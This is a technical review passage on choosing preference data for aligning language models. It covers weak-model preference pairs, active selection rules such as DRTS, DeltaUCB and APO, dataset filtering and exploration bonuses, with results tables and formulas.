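The first experiment used an artificial measure of quality, the number of section headings in bold type. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote 5.9 headings per response on average. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4, because the model imitated them. DPO on pairs in which three headings beat two raised the average to 81, with almost every word turned into a heading. The model had learned from these pairs to write more headings, but not when to stop. Reversing the pairs reduced the average to 1.1,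 and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it from the original 5.9.

In a second experiment, the paired responses differed in overall quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a weaker 3-billion-parameter model from the same family answered 50,000 prompts, and DPO trained the larger model to prefer its own answers. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Supervised fine-tuning on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the preferences reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain was small, but the model achieved it without training on any response better than its own.

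Their largest test started from the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model. Its developers had built a preference dataset from 271,000 prompts, using responses from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o scores. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used Qwen 2.5 3B to generate every preferred response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to generate every rejected one, without comparing the two responses.

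| Model or training data | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the preferred responses | 57.5 |
| Tülu 3 before preference training | 57.2 |
| After DPO on the original dataset | 63.0 |
| After DPO on 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| After DPO on 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |

Size is an imperfect guide to which response is better. GPT-4o's judgements matched the assumed preferences on 80.5% of the pairs, and using its judgements instead gave almost the same average, 62.9. The errors seem to have done little harm with this many pairs, but the same may not be true with a few thousand.

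Geng and colleagues tested how large the quality gap between the preferred and rejected responses should be. They built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen models, and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5. The trained policy improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The preferred response had to be roughly as good as the policy's own, but making it better than that had little further effect.

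In the two exceptions, pairs that matched the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the policy worse than it was before training. The probabilities of both responses fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy was unlearning behaviour better than its own. This fits Tang and colleagues' earlier finding that a small model learned little from pairs generated by a much stronger policy.

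### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple yes-or-no classifier. The classifier is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the true one. The cosine of this angle is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses at random. Suppose the student has a cosine of 0.7 (75% accuracy) and two teachers have cosines of 0.4 and 0.2 (63% and 56% accuracy).

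Training moves the student towards the better teacher's answers and away from the worse teacher's. Each teacher's direction is part truth and part error. Subtracting one from the other leaves 0.2 of the truth, plus the difference between their errors. With suitable training settings, the student improves if

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,e>0,$$

where $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines of the better and worse teacher, $\alpha_0$ is the student's, and $e$ measures how far the difference in the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. The first term here is $0.2\times0.51\approx0.10$. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors hardly ever line up, so $e$ is usually close to zero and the student improves even though both teachers are worse.

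The formula also suggests that this might stop working when the student is already accurate. At a cosine of 0.95, or 90% accuracy, the first term falls to 0.02, so a small overlap in errors is enough to cancel it. Language models trained on similar text may well share errors. The proof also requires training to stop at the right time, because a student that trains for too long learns the teachers' errors too.

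### Choosing pairs for their gap

You can't tell from model size which response to a particular prompt is better, so Melikidze and colleagues at ETH Zurich built a system that predicts the gap between responses for each prompt separately. Thirty open models, from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answer each prompt. An ensemble of 20 small networks then predicts a range of plausible rewards for each response, using disagreement among the networks as a measure of uncertainty.

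A selection rule picks two of the 30 responses, and Qwen 3, a language model with 235 billion parameters, labels the pair. It rates each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, then labels the response with the higher average as preferred. In a test, whole-number ratings left 15% of pairs tied. Each rating is therefore an average of the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability that Qwen 3 assigns to each, which removed the ties. The ensemble trains on the new labels after every 64 prompts.

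The system builds its ensemble's networks on top of an existing reward model, and its label budget does not count any preference data used to train that model.

The two new rules both look for a large gap. Suppose the ensemble predicts these ranges for the three answers in the earlier example:

| Response | Lowest plausible reward | Highest plausible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Brief | −0.2 | 2.2 |
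| Rambling | −3.2 | −2.8 |

DeltaUCB, named after the upper confidence bound, picks the pair with the largest gap between the highest plausible reward of one response and the lowest plausible reward of the other. The gap is 5.7 for full over rambling, 5.4 for brief over rambling and 2.7 for full over brief, so DeltaUCB sends the full and rambling answers for labelling. DRTS, or double reversed Thompson sampling, adds randomness. It draws a reward from each response's range and takes the response with the highest draw, then draws again and takes the response with the lowest. In this example the rambling answer always has the lowest draw, and the full answer has the highest about nine times in ten.

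Older rules would usually compare the full and brief answers. InfoMax picks the pair with the least certain outcome, and based on the ranges, the full answer's chance of beating the brief one could be anywhere from 33% to 94%. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) and MaxMinLCB were designed to find the best response, so they tend to compare the leading candidates with each other.

The team applied each rule to the roughly 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts and used DPO to train the same fine-tuned Tülu 3 model on each resulting dataset. They averaged its scores on four benchmarks, which test maths, instruction following, truthfulness and open-ended answers judged by a language model (AlpacaEval 2). They also trained a separate reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2. Before training, the Tülu 3 model averaged 0.506 on the four benchmarks and the reward model scored 0.290 on RewardBench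 2.

| Selection rule | Responses rated per prompt | Average rating of preferred response | Average gap | DPO gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.52 | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 3.67 | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | 2 | 4.86 | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 4.86 | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | 4.75 | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.71 | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
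| MaxMin (best and worst of all 30) | 30 | 4.93 | 3.32 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen (always the same two models) | 0 | 4.55 | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

DTS and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses but paired them with others almost as good, so DPO had little to learn from. InfoMax mostly chose responses from small, older models, because their quality was hard to predict. With DPO, all three methods did worse than choosing pairs at random. DRTS and DeltaUCB did as well as MaxMin with two ratings per prompt instead of 30.

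Policies trained on the first 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by either rule outperformed policies trained on 60,000 pairs selected at random or by any of the three older rules.

### How far the advantage over random choice extends

Over half of DRTS's advantage over random choice comes from AlpacaEval 2. On the other three benchmarks, DRTS's average gain is still larger, at 0.083 compared with 0.036 for random choice.

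The scores in the table also somewhat favour the active rules, because Melikidze and colleagues tuned each rule's settings on the benchmarks they report, separately for DPO and for reward models. When they repeated the selection with five random seeds, DRTS gained 0.114 with DPO and DeltaUCB 0.101, still more than twice as much as random choice. With reward models, the gains were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 from the single random-choice run. The reward-model repeats may have used the settings tuned for DPO, but they cast doubt on the active rules' advantage there.

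Reward models seem to need variety more than wide gaps. They improved more slowly as pairs were added, and took about 40,000 pairs to match random selection with the full dataset. On a larger set of 272,000 prompts, random selection produced a better reward model than DRTS, with a gain of 0.360 versus 0.348.

The choice of training loss made a surprisingly large difference. The team repeated the comparison with IPO and with SimPO, which drops the reference model and adjusts for response length.

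| Loss | Random | DRTS | DeltaUCB | DeltaQwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.046 | 0.127 | 0.120 | 0.137 |
| IPO | 0.123 | 0.158 | 0.126 | 0.098 |
| SimPO | 0.166 | 0.181 | 0.175 | 0.145 |

With SimPO, DRTS beat random choice by 0.015, which is about the normal variation between training runs. Switching from DPO to SimPO with random pairs gained more than switching from random pairs to DRTS with DPO. The active rules still approached their best scores with far fewer pairs, so they remain useful when labels are scarce. But a large advantage over random choice with DPO may not carry over to another loss.

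The experiment doesn't test online alignment, because the responses come from 30 other models and the policy begins training only after the selection is finished, even though the system chooses data step by step. Sixteen responses sampled from a single policy would normally differ much less than responses from models with 0.5 and 671 billion parameters, so a rule that selects for wide gaps would have fewer such gaps to choose from.

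### The best DPO result used no labels

DeltaQwen applies the method of Geng and colleagues to newer models, always preferring Qwen 3 32B's response to Qwen 3 0.6B's. It had the highest DPO gain on the UltraFeedback prompts, so a team that wants to improve a model on common tasks with DPO may not need preference labels. Any claim about how many labels an active method saves should therefore include a comparison with a method that uses no preference labels.

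DeltaQwen's lead depends on including AlpacaEval 2. Without that benchmark, its average gain was 0.077, slightly less than that of DRTS. Its weakness was clearer in training reward models, where its gain of 0.100 was about a third of the gain from random choice. It also did worse than random choice with IPO and SimPO. Melikidze and colleagues blame a lack of variety, since every pair comes from the same two models. A reward model trained on such pairs might learn to recognize the larger model's style and have little basis for comparing two good answers from other sources.

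The method also works only when one available model is reliably better than another at the task. Model size doesn't indicate whether a particular group of people prefers brief answers or how cautious medical advice should be, and human labels are hardest to replace for questions like these.

### Filtering a stored dataset

If wide gaps are useful, a team might also improve an existing dataset by discarding pairs with narrow ones. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argues that noisy labels make a model underestimate how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose labellers would choose the better response 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2.2. If one label in five is then flipped at random, the better response wins only 74% of the time, and the model learns a difference of about 1.05. With enough noise, the model would learn no preference.

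Label noise lowers the model's estimates of the differences between responses. Selecting pairs with large measured differences offsets this, because noise is less likely to reverse a large difference and because some of those differences are large partly due to noise, which pushes the estimates back up. But with too much selection, the labels in the remaining pairs may never conflict. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the policy becomes more extreme, so training needs regularization or an early stop.

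Measuring the difference reliably is difficult because reward models often give different values for the same pair. Deng and colleagues combine an external reward model with a small language model trained with DPO on a random part of the dataset. The changes in the small model's probabilities after training serve as its rewards. They convert each measured difference into a probability that the label is correct, then combine the two probabilities as if they were independent evidence. Two values of 0.7 give 0.84, whereas values of 0.9 and 0.2 give only 0.69. A pair therefore ranks highly only if neither source gives its label a low probability of being correct.

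Training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback, or about 6,000 pairs, gave AlpacaEval 2 scores 3 to 8 points higher than training on the whole dataset, across several Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. In a periodic version, in which the policy generated new responses and a reward model labelled them, training on the best 25% of pairs gave a score about 3 points higher than training on all of them. This version is closer to online training, and its result suggests that many on-policy pairs are redundant. The filter reduces training time but not the number of labels needed.

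### Should difficult pairs stay in?

Deng and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether difficult pairs help or hinder preference training. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that separate training runs learned the pairs in a similar order, and that the most difficult pairs made the final model worse. Removing them raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9% to 16%. Larger models could use more difficult pairs, so the right difficulty cut-off depends on the model and may change as it improves.

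Filters based on gap and on difficulty remove many of the same pairs, and both can remove too much. A predicted preference near 50% may mean that two responses are equally good or that people disagree about them, and more labels won't change that. It may also mean that the model has not yet learned which response is better. A new label may be most valuable for such pairs, and removing every close call from a stored dataset leaves the model few examples from which to learn the difference.

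## How does an algorithm choose which comparisons to have labelled?

A selection rule scores the candidate comparisons and sends the highest-scoring ones for labelling. Most scores estimate how much information a label would add. They may use disagreement between several reward models, the unpredictability of the policy's responses, or how rarely the same kind of difference between responses appeared in earlier comparisons. In theory, a good rule can need far fewer labels than random choice. But the proofs assume a much simpler model than a neural network, and in many experiments the same reward model supplied the labels and scored the results.

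### Uncertainty that a label can reduce

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that more labels would reduce, as opposed to real disagreement among people. An ensemble can estimate it. Suppose four reward models, trained from different random starting points, predict how often labellers would prefer response A to response B:

| Comparison | Four predictions | Average | Variance |
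|---|---|---|---|
| Two poems | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two medical answers | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Suppose a labeller prefers A, and developers reweight the models by the probability each gave to that preference. For the poems, every model gave it 50%, so the weights and the average prediction stay the same. For the medical answers, the weights change from 25% each to 5%, 45%, 10% and 40%, and the average prediction rises to 75%.

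The total uncertainty about a label splits exactly into two parts. With $K$ models, predictions $p_k$ and an average of $\bar p$,

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\frac1K\sum_{k}p_k(1-p_k)+\frac1K\sum_{k}(p_k-\bar p)^2.$$

The total uncertainty on the left is 0.25 for both comparisons. The middle term is the label noise that the models predict, and the last term, the epistemic part, is how much their predictions differ. All of the uncertainty about the poems is noise, but half of the uncertainty about the medical answers is epistemic.

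A single model's prediction cannot separate the two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) measures uncertainty by the predicted probability itself. This takes little compute, but it would rate the poems and the medical answers as equally worth labelling.

### Ensemble disagreement and Thompson sampling

The simplest ensemble rule selects the pair with the largest variance across models in $p_k=\sigma(r_k(x,y_1)-r_k(x,y_2))$, where $r_k$ is the reward given by model $k$. Christiano and colleagues used a version of it in 2017. The rule uses the variance in probabilities rather than rewards because models can predict very different reward differences and still agree on which response is better. For example, two models that predict reward differences of 4 and 8 both give $y_1$ at least a 98% chance of winning. Two models that predict −1 and 1 are closer together,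 but they rank the responses in opposite orders.

The rule's weakness is that models can agree and still be wrong. Models trained on the same labels may all learn to overrate long answers, and their variance would then be low where they are wrong. If all four models started with the same untrained output, they would also agree on 50% for every comparison, as they did for the poems. Ensembles therefore need a source of variety, such as different starting weights or different samples of the data. Many small output heads on one network need less compute than separate networks, but they all miss whatever that network fails to represent.

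High variance can also draw labels towards strange responses that the policy should never give. Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s for choosing between uncertain options, concentrates on responses that might be the best. The algorithm draws a reward model at random from the ensemble and takes that model's favourite response, then draws again to find an opponent:

$$y_1=\arg\max_{y}\,r_k(x,y),\qquad y_2=\arg\max_{y\neq y_1}\,r_{k'}(x,y),\qquad k,k'\ \text{drawn at random}.$$

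If a full answer scores highest under three of the four models and a brief one scores highest under the fourth, the first draw gives the full answer 75% of the time. Labellers almost never see a response that no model scores highly, so the method is suitable for live users. But as the models come to agree on the top-scoring responses, the two draws return responses of almost equal quality, a weakness that DRTS avoids.

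### Response entropy and reward margin

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, avoid the cost of an ensemble by using only the policy. Their rule has two stages. It first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the policy's responses are, which it estimates from $N$ samples:

$$\hat H(x)=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\pi_\theta(y_n\mid x).$$

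Among these prompts, it then picks the pairs with the largest margin $|\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)|$, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward from DPO. The active method that Oh and colleagues test uses the same two stages.

Entropy measures how many ways the policy might answer, which can have little to do with what people prefer. A request for a poem has high entropy even if the policy knows exactly what readers like. Longer responses also tend to add more to the sum. A response of 100 tokens that each had a 50% chance contributes 69, while a response of ten tokens that each had a 10% chance contributes only 23, although the policy was much less sure of each token.

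The margin stage favours pairs with large margins, contrary to the usual advice to ask about close calls. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this works best early in training, when the implicit rewards are unreliable. A large margin then often favours the wrong response, so the label corrects a serious mistake. Later, most large margins favour the right response, so the labels change little. In the paper's experiments, the rule worked well on Gemma-2B, but on Llama-2-7B it started well and then fell behind, doing worse than random choice.

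### Differences that earlier labels have missed

Suppose again that reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as length, politeness and accuracy, so that each label helps to determine the weights only of features in which the two responses differ. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, build a rule called APO on this idea. Let $z$ be the list of feature differences between two responses. The rule keeps a running total of the comparisons labelled so far,

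$$V=\lambda I+\sum_s z_s z_s^\top,$$

where the constant $\lambda$ gives every feature a small starting value. It then picks the pair with the largest width, $\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1}z}$, which is proportional to the margin of error on the predicted reward difference.

For example, take $\lambda=1$ and suppose the labelled pairs each differ by one unit in a single feature: 99 in length, three in politeness and four in accuracy. The diagonal entries of $V$ for these features are then 100, 4 and 5. A new pair that differs by one unit has a width of 0.10 for length, 0.50 for politeness and 0.45 for accuracy, so the rule selects the politeness pair for labelling. The rule needs only one model and one matrix instead of an ensemble, but it does not account for any quality missing from the features, however much it matters to people.

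The width treats all past labels as equally informative, although a label on a foregone conclusion says little. Fisher information, a standard measure of how much data reveals about unknown weights, corrects this by multiplying each $z_sz_s^\top$ by $p_s(1-p_s)$, where $p_s$ is the predicted preference. The factor is 0.25 for an even match and 0.01 when one side wins 99% of the time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the aim as maximizing the determinant of the resulting matrix $H$. When choosing a single pair, this amounts to maximizing

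$$p(1-p)\,z^\top H^{-1}z.$$

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) apply this approach, which they call active reward modeling, to the last layer of a neural reward model. They argue that good comparisons explore new features and have moderate reward differences. The formula shows why moderate differences do better than near-ties. If two responses differ twice as much in politeness, $z^\top H^{-1}z$ is four times as large, but the larger reward difference also makes the label more predictable. When reward differences grow in proportion to feature differences, the product is largest at a reward difference of about 2.4, where labellers choose the better response 92% of the time.

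Shen and colleagues also found that labels were considerably more useful when some comparisons were between responses to different prompts. A labeller might have to say whether a recipe is a better answer to one request than a poem is to another. These comparisons add new information because comparing responses to the same prompt doesn't establish how rewards for different prompts relate, but they are probably harder for people to make.

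### Gradients as features

While a policy is training, it has no fixed list of features. Lin and colleagues use gradients instead. The gradient of a response's implicit reward lists how much that reward would change with a small change in each of the policy's parameters, so two responses with similar gradients affect training in similar ways. ActiveDPO labels the pair with the largest

$$\big\|\nabla r_\theta(x,y_1)-\nabla r_\theta(x,y_2)\big\|_{V^{-1}},$$

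which is the width from the previous example with a difference in gradients in place of $z$.

A full gradient has one number for every parameter, or billions of numbers per response. The team therefore computes gradients only for LoRA weights, a small set of trainable additions equal to 1% to 2% of the model's size, and compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers with a random projection. Larger projections did not improve results further. The team also scales all gradients to the same magnitude, because a gradient's magnitude depends on how long the response is. The paper contradicts itself on whether long or short responses would have the advantage without scaling, but scaling improved results on question answering and made little difference on summaries.

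The rule was tested with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on summarizing Reddit posts and writing long answers to questions from the WebGPT dataset. In each round, the policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 possible pairs, and the rule chose 50 for labelling. Public reward models trained on human preferences labelled these pairs and then scored the trained policy's responses to 100 prompts.

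Lin and colleagues report that ActiveDPO earned higher average rewards than random choice across the models and tasks. The size of the advantage is hard to judge because they plot reward model scores, which have no natural scale, rather than the number of labels saved. In one test, the selection rules scored about the same by the last round. The team expects the rules to differ less when the model is larger or the labels are noisier, and both conditions are common in practice. ActiveDPO also beat APO, but the comparison was uneven because APO had to choose from responses written before training, as in its original design, while ActiveDPO received new ones every round.

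Another experiment supports choosing data to suit the policy being trained. The team fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two separate sets of demonstrations, then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. One dataset produced the best result for one version and the worst for the other. A fixed list of useful comparisons would therefore not suit every model, nor perhaps the same model at different points in training.

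### Filling a batch

Labelling one pair at a time is slow, so most algorithms choose a whole batch at once. Choosing the 64 pairs with the highest scores can waste nearly all of the batch. Continuing the example, suppose the width is 0.50 for politeness and 0.45 for accuracy, and the pool has 64 pairs that differ in politeness and 64 that differ in accuracy. Every politeness pair scores higher than every accuracy pair, so the batch contains only politeness pairs. Labelling them reduces the width for politeness to 0.12 but leaves the width for accuracy at 0.45. In a real pool, the politeness pairs could be 64 versions of the same request for a tactful email.

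The remedy is to update $V$ after each choice. The algorithm can do this before any label arrives, because $V$ depends on the features and not on which response wins. One politeness pair raises the politeness entry from 4 to 5, equal to the accuracy entry, and the algorithm then alternates between the two. With the same 64 labels, both widths fall to about 0.17. ActiveDPO updates its matrix this way. Das and colleagues prove their guarantee for an algorithm that chooses one pair at a time, but their practical version takes the top-ranked pairs without updating between choices, so it risks selecting near-duplicates.

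A joint design criterion scores the batch as a whole. If the criterion is the determinant of $V$, the product of its two entries, the batch of 64 politeness pairs scores $68\times5=340$ and a nearly even split scores $37\times36=1{,}332$. There are more than $10^{130}$ ways to choose 64 pairs from 3,000, too many to check, so algorithms usually build the batch by repeatedly adding the best remaining pair.

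Other methods don't need a reward model. Coreset selection, which Oh and colleagues list among the classic approaches, picks examples so that every remaining one is close to a chosen one. Allowing only one pair per prompt, as Asghari and colleagues do, also prevents the most obvious duplicates, but it doesn't exclude similar questions from different prompts. Too much emphasis on variety can select garbled or irrelevant examples, because these may be the most unusual items in the pool. Random choice reflects the pool's variety without extra computation, which is one reason it is a strong baseline.

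### Exploration bonuses

All of these rules choose among responses that the policy has already written. An exploration bonus changes what it writes next. The algorithm labels whatever the policy produces and adds a term to the training objective that favours unfamiliar responses:

$$\max_\pi\;\; \sum_s\log\sigma\big(\beta\,m_\pi(x_s;y_s^w,y_s^l)\big)+\alpha\,G(\pi).$$

The sum is the ordinary DPO objective, where $m_\pi$ is the difference between the two responses' log-probability ratios. $G$ is the bonus, and $\alpha$ sets its strength.

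Exploratory preference optimization (XPO), which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the bonus $G(\pi)=-\sum_s\log\pi(\tilde y_s\mid x_s)$, where each $\tilde y_s$ comes from a sampling policy such as the reference model. Like the extra term in HPO, this bonus pushes the policy away from typical responses. If the new responses are bad, later labels will make them less likely again. The bonus is crude because it treats all departures from typical responses alike, whether or not earlier labels have settled their quality.

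Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the bonus depend on the labels collected so far. Their method, DEPO, uses

$$G(\pi)=\sum_s\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_s'\mid x_s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_s'\mid x_s)}+b_s\right),\qquad b_s=\gamma\sqrt{\psi_s^\top V^{-1}\psi_s},$$

where $y_s'$ is a sampled response, $\psi_s$ is the feature difference for its pair and $b_s$ is again a width. The features come from the last layer of a frozen model, compressed to 512 numbers.

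Adding $b_s$ strengthens the push towards some uncertain responses and weakens it towards others, because the push is proportional to the slope of $\sigma$, which is steepest at zero. A width of 2 raises the slope from 0.05 to 0.20 for a response with an implicit reward of −3, but lowers it from 0.25 to 0.10 for a response with an implicit reward of 0. DEPO therefore mainly strengthens the push towards responses that training has made less likely on the basis of little evidence. This fits the team's stated worry that sparse feedback can make a policy abandon good behaviour too early.

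The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with each method. A public reward model labelled the comparisons and scored the responses to held-out prompts. In a separate test on programming problems, the team used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and labelled the program that passed more test cases as the preferred one.

| Method | Win rate on held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2 score | Medium programming problems solved |
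|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 72.5% | 36.1 | 14.5% |
| XPO | 72.9% | 38.2 | 15.2% |
| POPO (DEPO without $b_s$) | 73.2% | 40.1 | 15.0% |
| DEPO | 74.1% | 41.6 | 18.8% |

DEPO leads throughout, but its advantage on held-out prompts is small and depends on tuning. On AlpacaEval prompts, with the reward model as judge, DEPO's win rate was 92.8%, compared with 91.2% for plain DPO, which has no bonus. Doubling the bonus weight $\alpha$ reduced DEPO's win rate to 89.6%, and cutting $\alpha$ to a tenth of the chosen value reduced it to 90.2%, both below plain DPO. A very weak bonus should behave almost like plain DPO, so the drop at a tenth suggests that differences of a point or so may be noise.

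The accompanying proof is less of an improvement than it appears. Zhang and colleagues show that, over $T$ rounds with $d$ features, the loss from exploring grows as $\sqrt{dT/\gamma_0}$ instead of the usual $d\sqrt T$, where $\gamma_0$ measures how well the comparisons cover the least-covered direction. But they assume that no feature difference has a length above 1. Because that length is spread over $d$ directions, $\gamma_0$ can be at most $1/d$, so the new expression can never be smaller than the old one.

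### Which prompts to work on

An algorithm can also choose which prompts get new responses. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that generating responses took 72% of the time in their online DPO runs, compared with 28% for training and 0.1% for scoring with a reward model. To reduce generation time, their method, *OPTune*, ranks the prompts in each round after the first by the reward of their latest responses. It generates new responses only for the lowest-ranked share and reuses the old pairs for the rest. An optional change to the DPO loss gives more weight to pairs with a large reward difference.

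The reported gain is in training speed, not in labels. Regenerating half the responses removes 36% of the total time, which makes a run 1.56 times as fast, and regenerating 70% makes it 1.27 times as fast. These speedups follow almost entirely from the timings, so the experiments had to show that quality doesn't suffer. They used a 7-billion-parameter model and 48,000 prompts, with all preferences from a reward model. Policies that regenerated 50% or 70% of the responses were comparable to those that regenerated everything, as judged by GPT-4.

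The case for the ranking itself is weaker. Chen and colleagues found that the lower-ranked half of the prompts produced 69% of the next round's increase in reward. Some of that increase would happen without any learning, because a prompt with unlucky samples in one round will usually score higher in the next. Rewards are also hard to compare across prompts, so a low score may come from a prompt whose answers all score low.

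On AlpacaEval 2, choosing the lowest-ranked 70% gave a win rate of 16.5%, compared with 15.4% for a random 70%. At 50%, the win rates were closer, at 15.6% and 15.3%, and the random version did slightly better on four standard benchmarks. Eight people also rated the responses; few of these experiments include human ratings. They preferred OPTune to random selection 24% of the time, preferred random selection 15% of the time, and otherwise saw no clear difference.

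With human labellers, reusing old pairs would also reduce the number of new labels needed, since those pairs are already labelled. But the ranking requires a numerical score for every prompt, which a preference label doesn't provide, so the team would still need a reward model it trusted.

### When random prompts miss the one that matters

Das and colleagues prove that choosing prompts at random can leave a gap that does not shrink as labels accumulate, as long as the budget stays far below the number of prompts. Their example has two features, and every prompt has one better and one worse response. With 10,000 prompts, it looks like this:

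| | Feature differences $z$ | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | $(1,\,0)$ | 9,999 |
| Unusual prompt | $(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ | 1 |

The true weights are $\alpha\,(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ with $\alpha\approx18.4$. The better response therefore leads by 9.2 on every prompt, and labellers choose it 99.99% of the time.

With 100 randomly chosen prompts, there is a 98% chance that the unusual prompt is missing and every label favours the better response. The best-fitting weights of the allowed size are then $(\alpha,0)$. They rank the responses correctly on all the ordinary prompts but wrongly on the unusual one, where the policy loses 9.2 points of reward. If prompts are instead selected by width, the unusual one is among the first two labelled. With one label from each kind of prompt, both favouring the better response, the fit recovers the true weights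 exactly.

The result depends on measuring performance by the worst prompt. Random choice loses about 0.0009 points on average over all 10,000 prompts. The worst case may be the right measure for a system in which one rare failure could be serious, but for a general assistant, the same example could be used to argue that random choice is good enough.

In the published version of the paper, Das and colleagues (2025) also prove a lower bound. If the possible responses form a $d$-dimensional hypercube in feature space, the gap after $T$ labels is at least of order

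$$\frac{d}{\sqrt T}.$$

Keeping the same gap with twice as many features therefore takes four times as many labels. APO matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor and a constant that depends on how one-sided preferences can be. In the 2024 version, this constant is the square root of the largest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$. It is about 12 if reward differences never exceed 5, but at least 10,000 in the example above. APO's guarantee is therefore useless for that example, which shows the danger of random choice, even though APO's selection rule solves the problem.

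The proofs assume Bradley-Terry labels and rewards that are a weighted sum of known, fixed features. The policy picks the response with the highest estimated reward, with no KL penalty. Das and colleagues extend the guarantee to other reward functions of limited complexity, but training a whole language model departs from the assumptions in ways that affect selection. The model's features change with every update, so a matrix built from earlier features may show good coverage of differences that the network now represents quite differently. The model also has to write its responses rather than pick one from a list. Freezing the network and training only its last layer comes closest to the theory, but the model then can't learn any feature that the frozen network lacks.

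The APO experiments selected comparisons in this kind of setting. With GPT-2 and film reviews, a sentiment classifier ranked the responses in 5,000 pairs. A reward model trained on the 5% of pairs chosen by APO (250 labels) was more accurate than one trained on a random 40% (2,000 labels). With Gemma-2B and 2,000 labels on Anthropic's dialogue data, the APO policy won 60% of comparisons with the random-choice policy. A reward model provided the reference rewards and judged the winners. The pool also favoured active selection, because the researchers had deliberately filled over half of it with near-ties to make careful choice matter more.

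### Getting the ranking right

A wide margin of error does not always leave the ranking in doubt. Suppose one pair has an estimated reward difference of 4, give or take 2, and another has 0.3, give or take 1. APO would ask about the wider interval, although it lies entirely above zero and the better response is already clear. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose scoring each pair by how far its interval extends past zero on the less likely side:

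$$D(z)-|z^\top\hat\theta|,$$

where $\hat\theta$ contains the estimated weights and $D(z)$ is the margin of error. The clear pair scores $2-4=-2$ and the doubtful one $1-0.3=0.7$, so the doubtful pair goes to the labeller.

The new rule can need far fewer labels. In their example, each of $d$ pairs tests a different feature, and the true reward difference is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small $\varepsilon$. A rule based on width alone keeps requesting labels for all the pairs until it has ranked the hardest one, which takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels. The new rule stops requesting labels for a pair once its ranking is clear, and needs on the order of $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 features and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

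Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate algorithm that plans in rounds which comparisons to have labelled, and prove a lower bound on the number of labels any reliable method needs. The main term in the number of labels their algorithm needs is within a constant factor of this bound. The factor is about 1.2 if no true reward difference exceeds 2, and about 19 if the limit is 5. Like the analysis of APO, theirs assumes fixed features and a correct linear model.

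The main experiment used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which people had labelled. A frozen Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters turned responses into features, and each rule chose 50 pairs at a time to train a linear reward model. Over 50 runs, reward models trained on the new rule's choices predicted held-out human preferences more accurately than those trained on random pairs or on pairs chosen by four other rules. A determinant-based rule did well at first and then stalled. Choosing the pairs with predicted preferences closest to 50% started slowly but caught up. That rule failed badly on artificial data in which the 40 hardest of 100 pairs all tested nearly the same thing, because it used its labels on those pairs and the reward model learned little about the rest.

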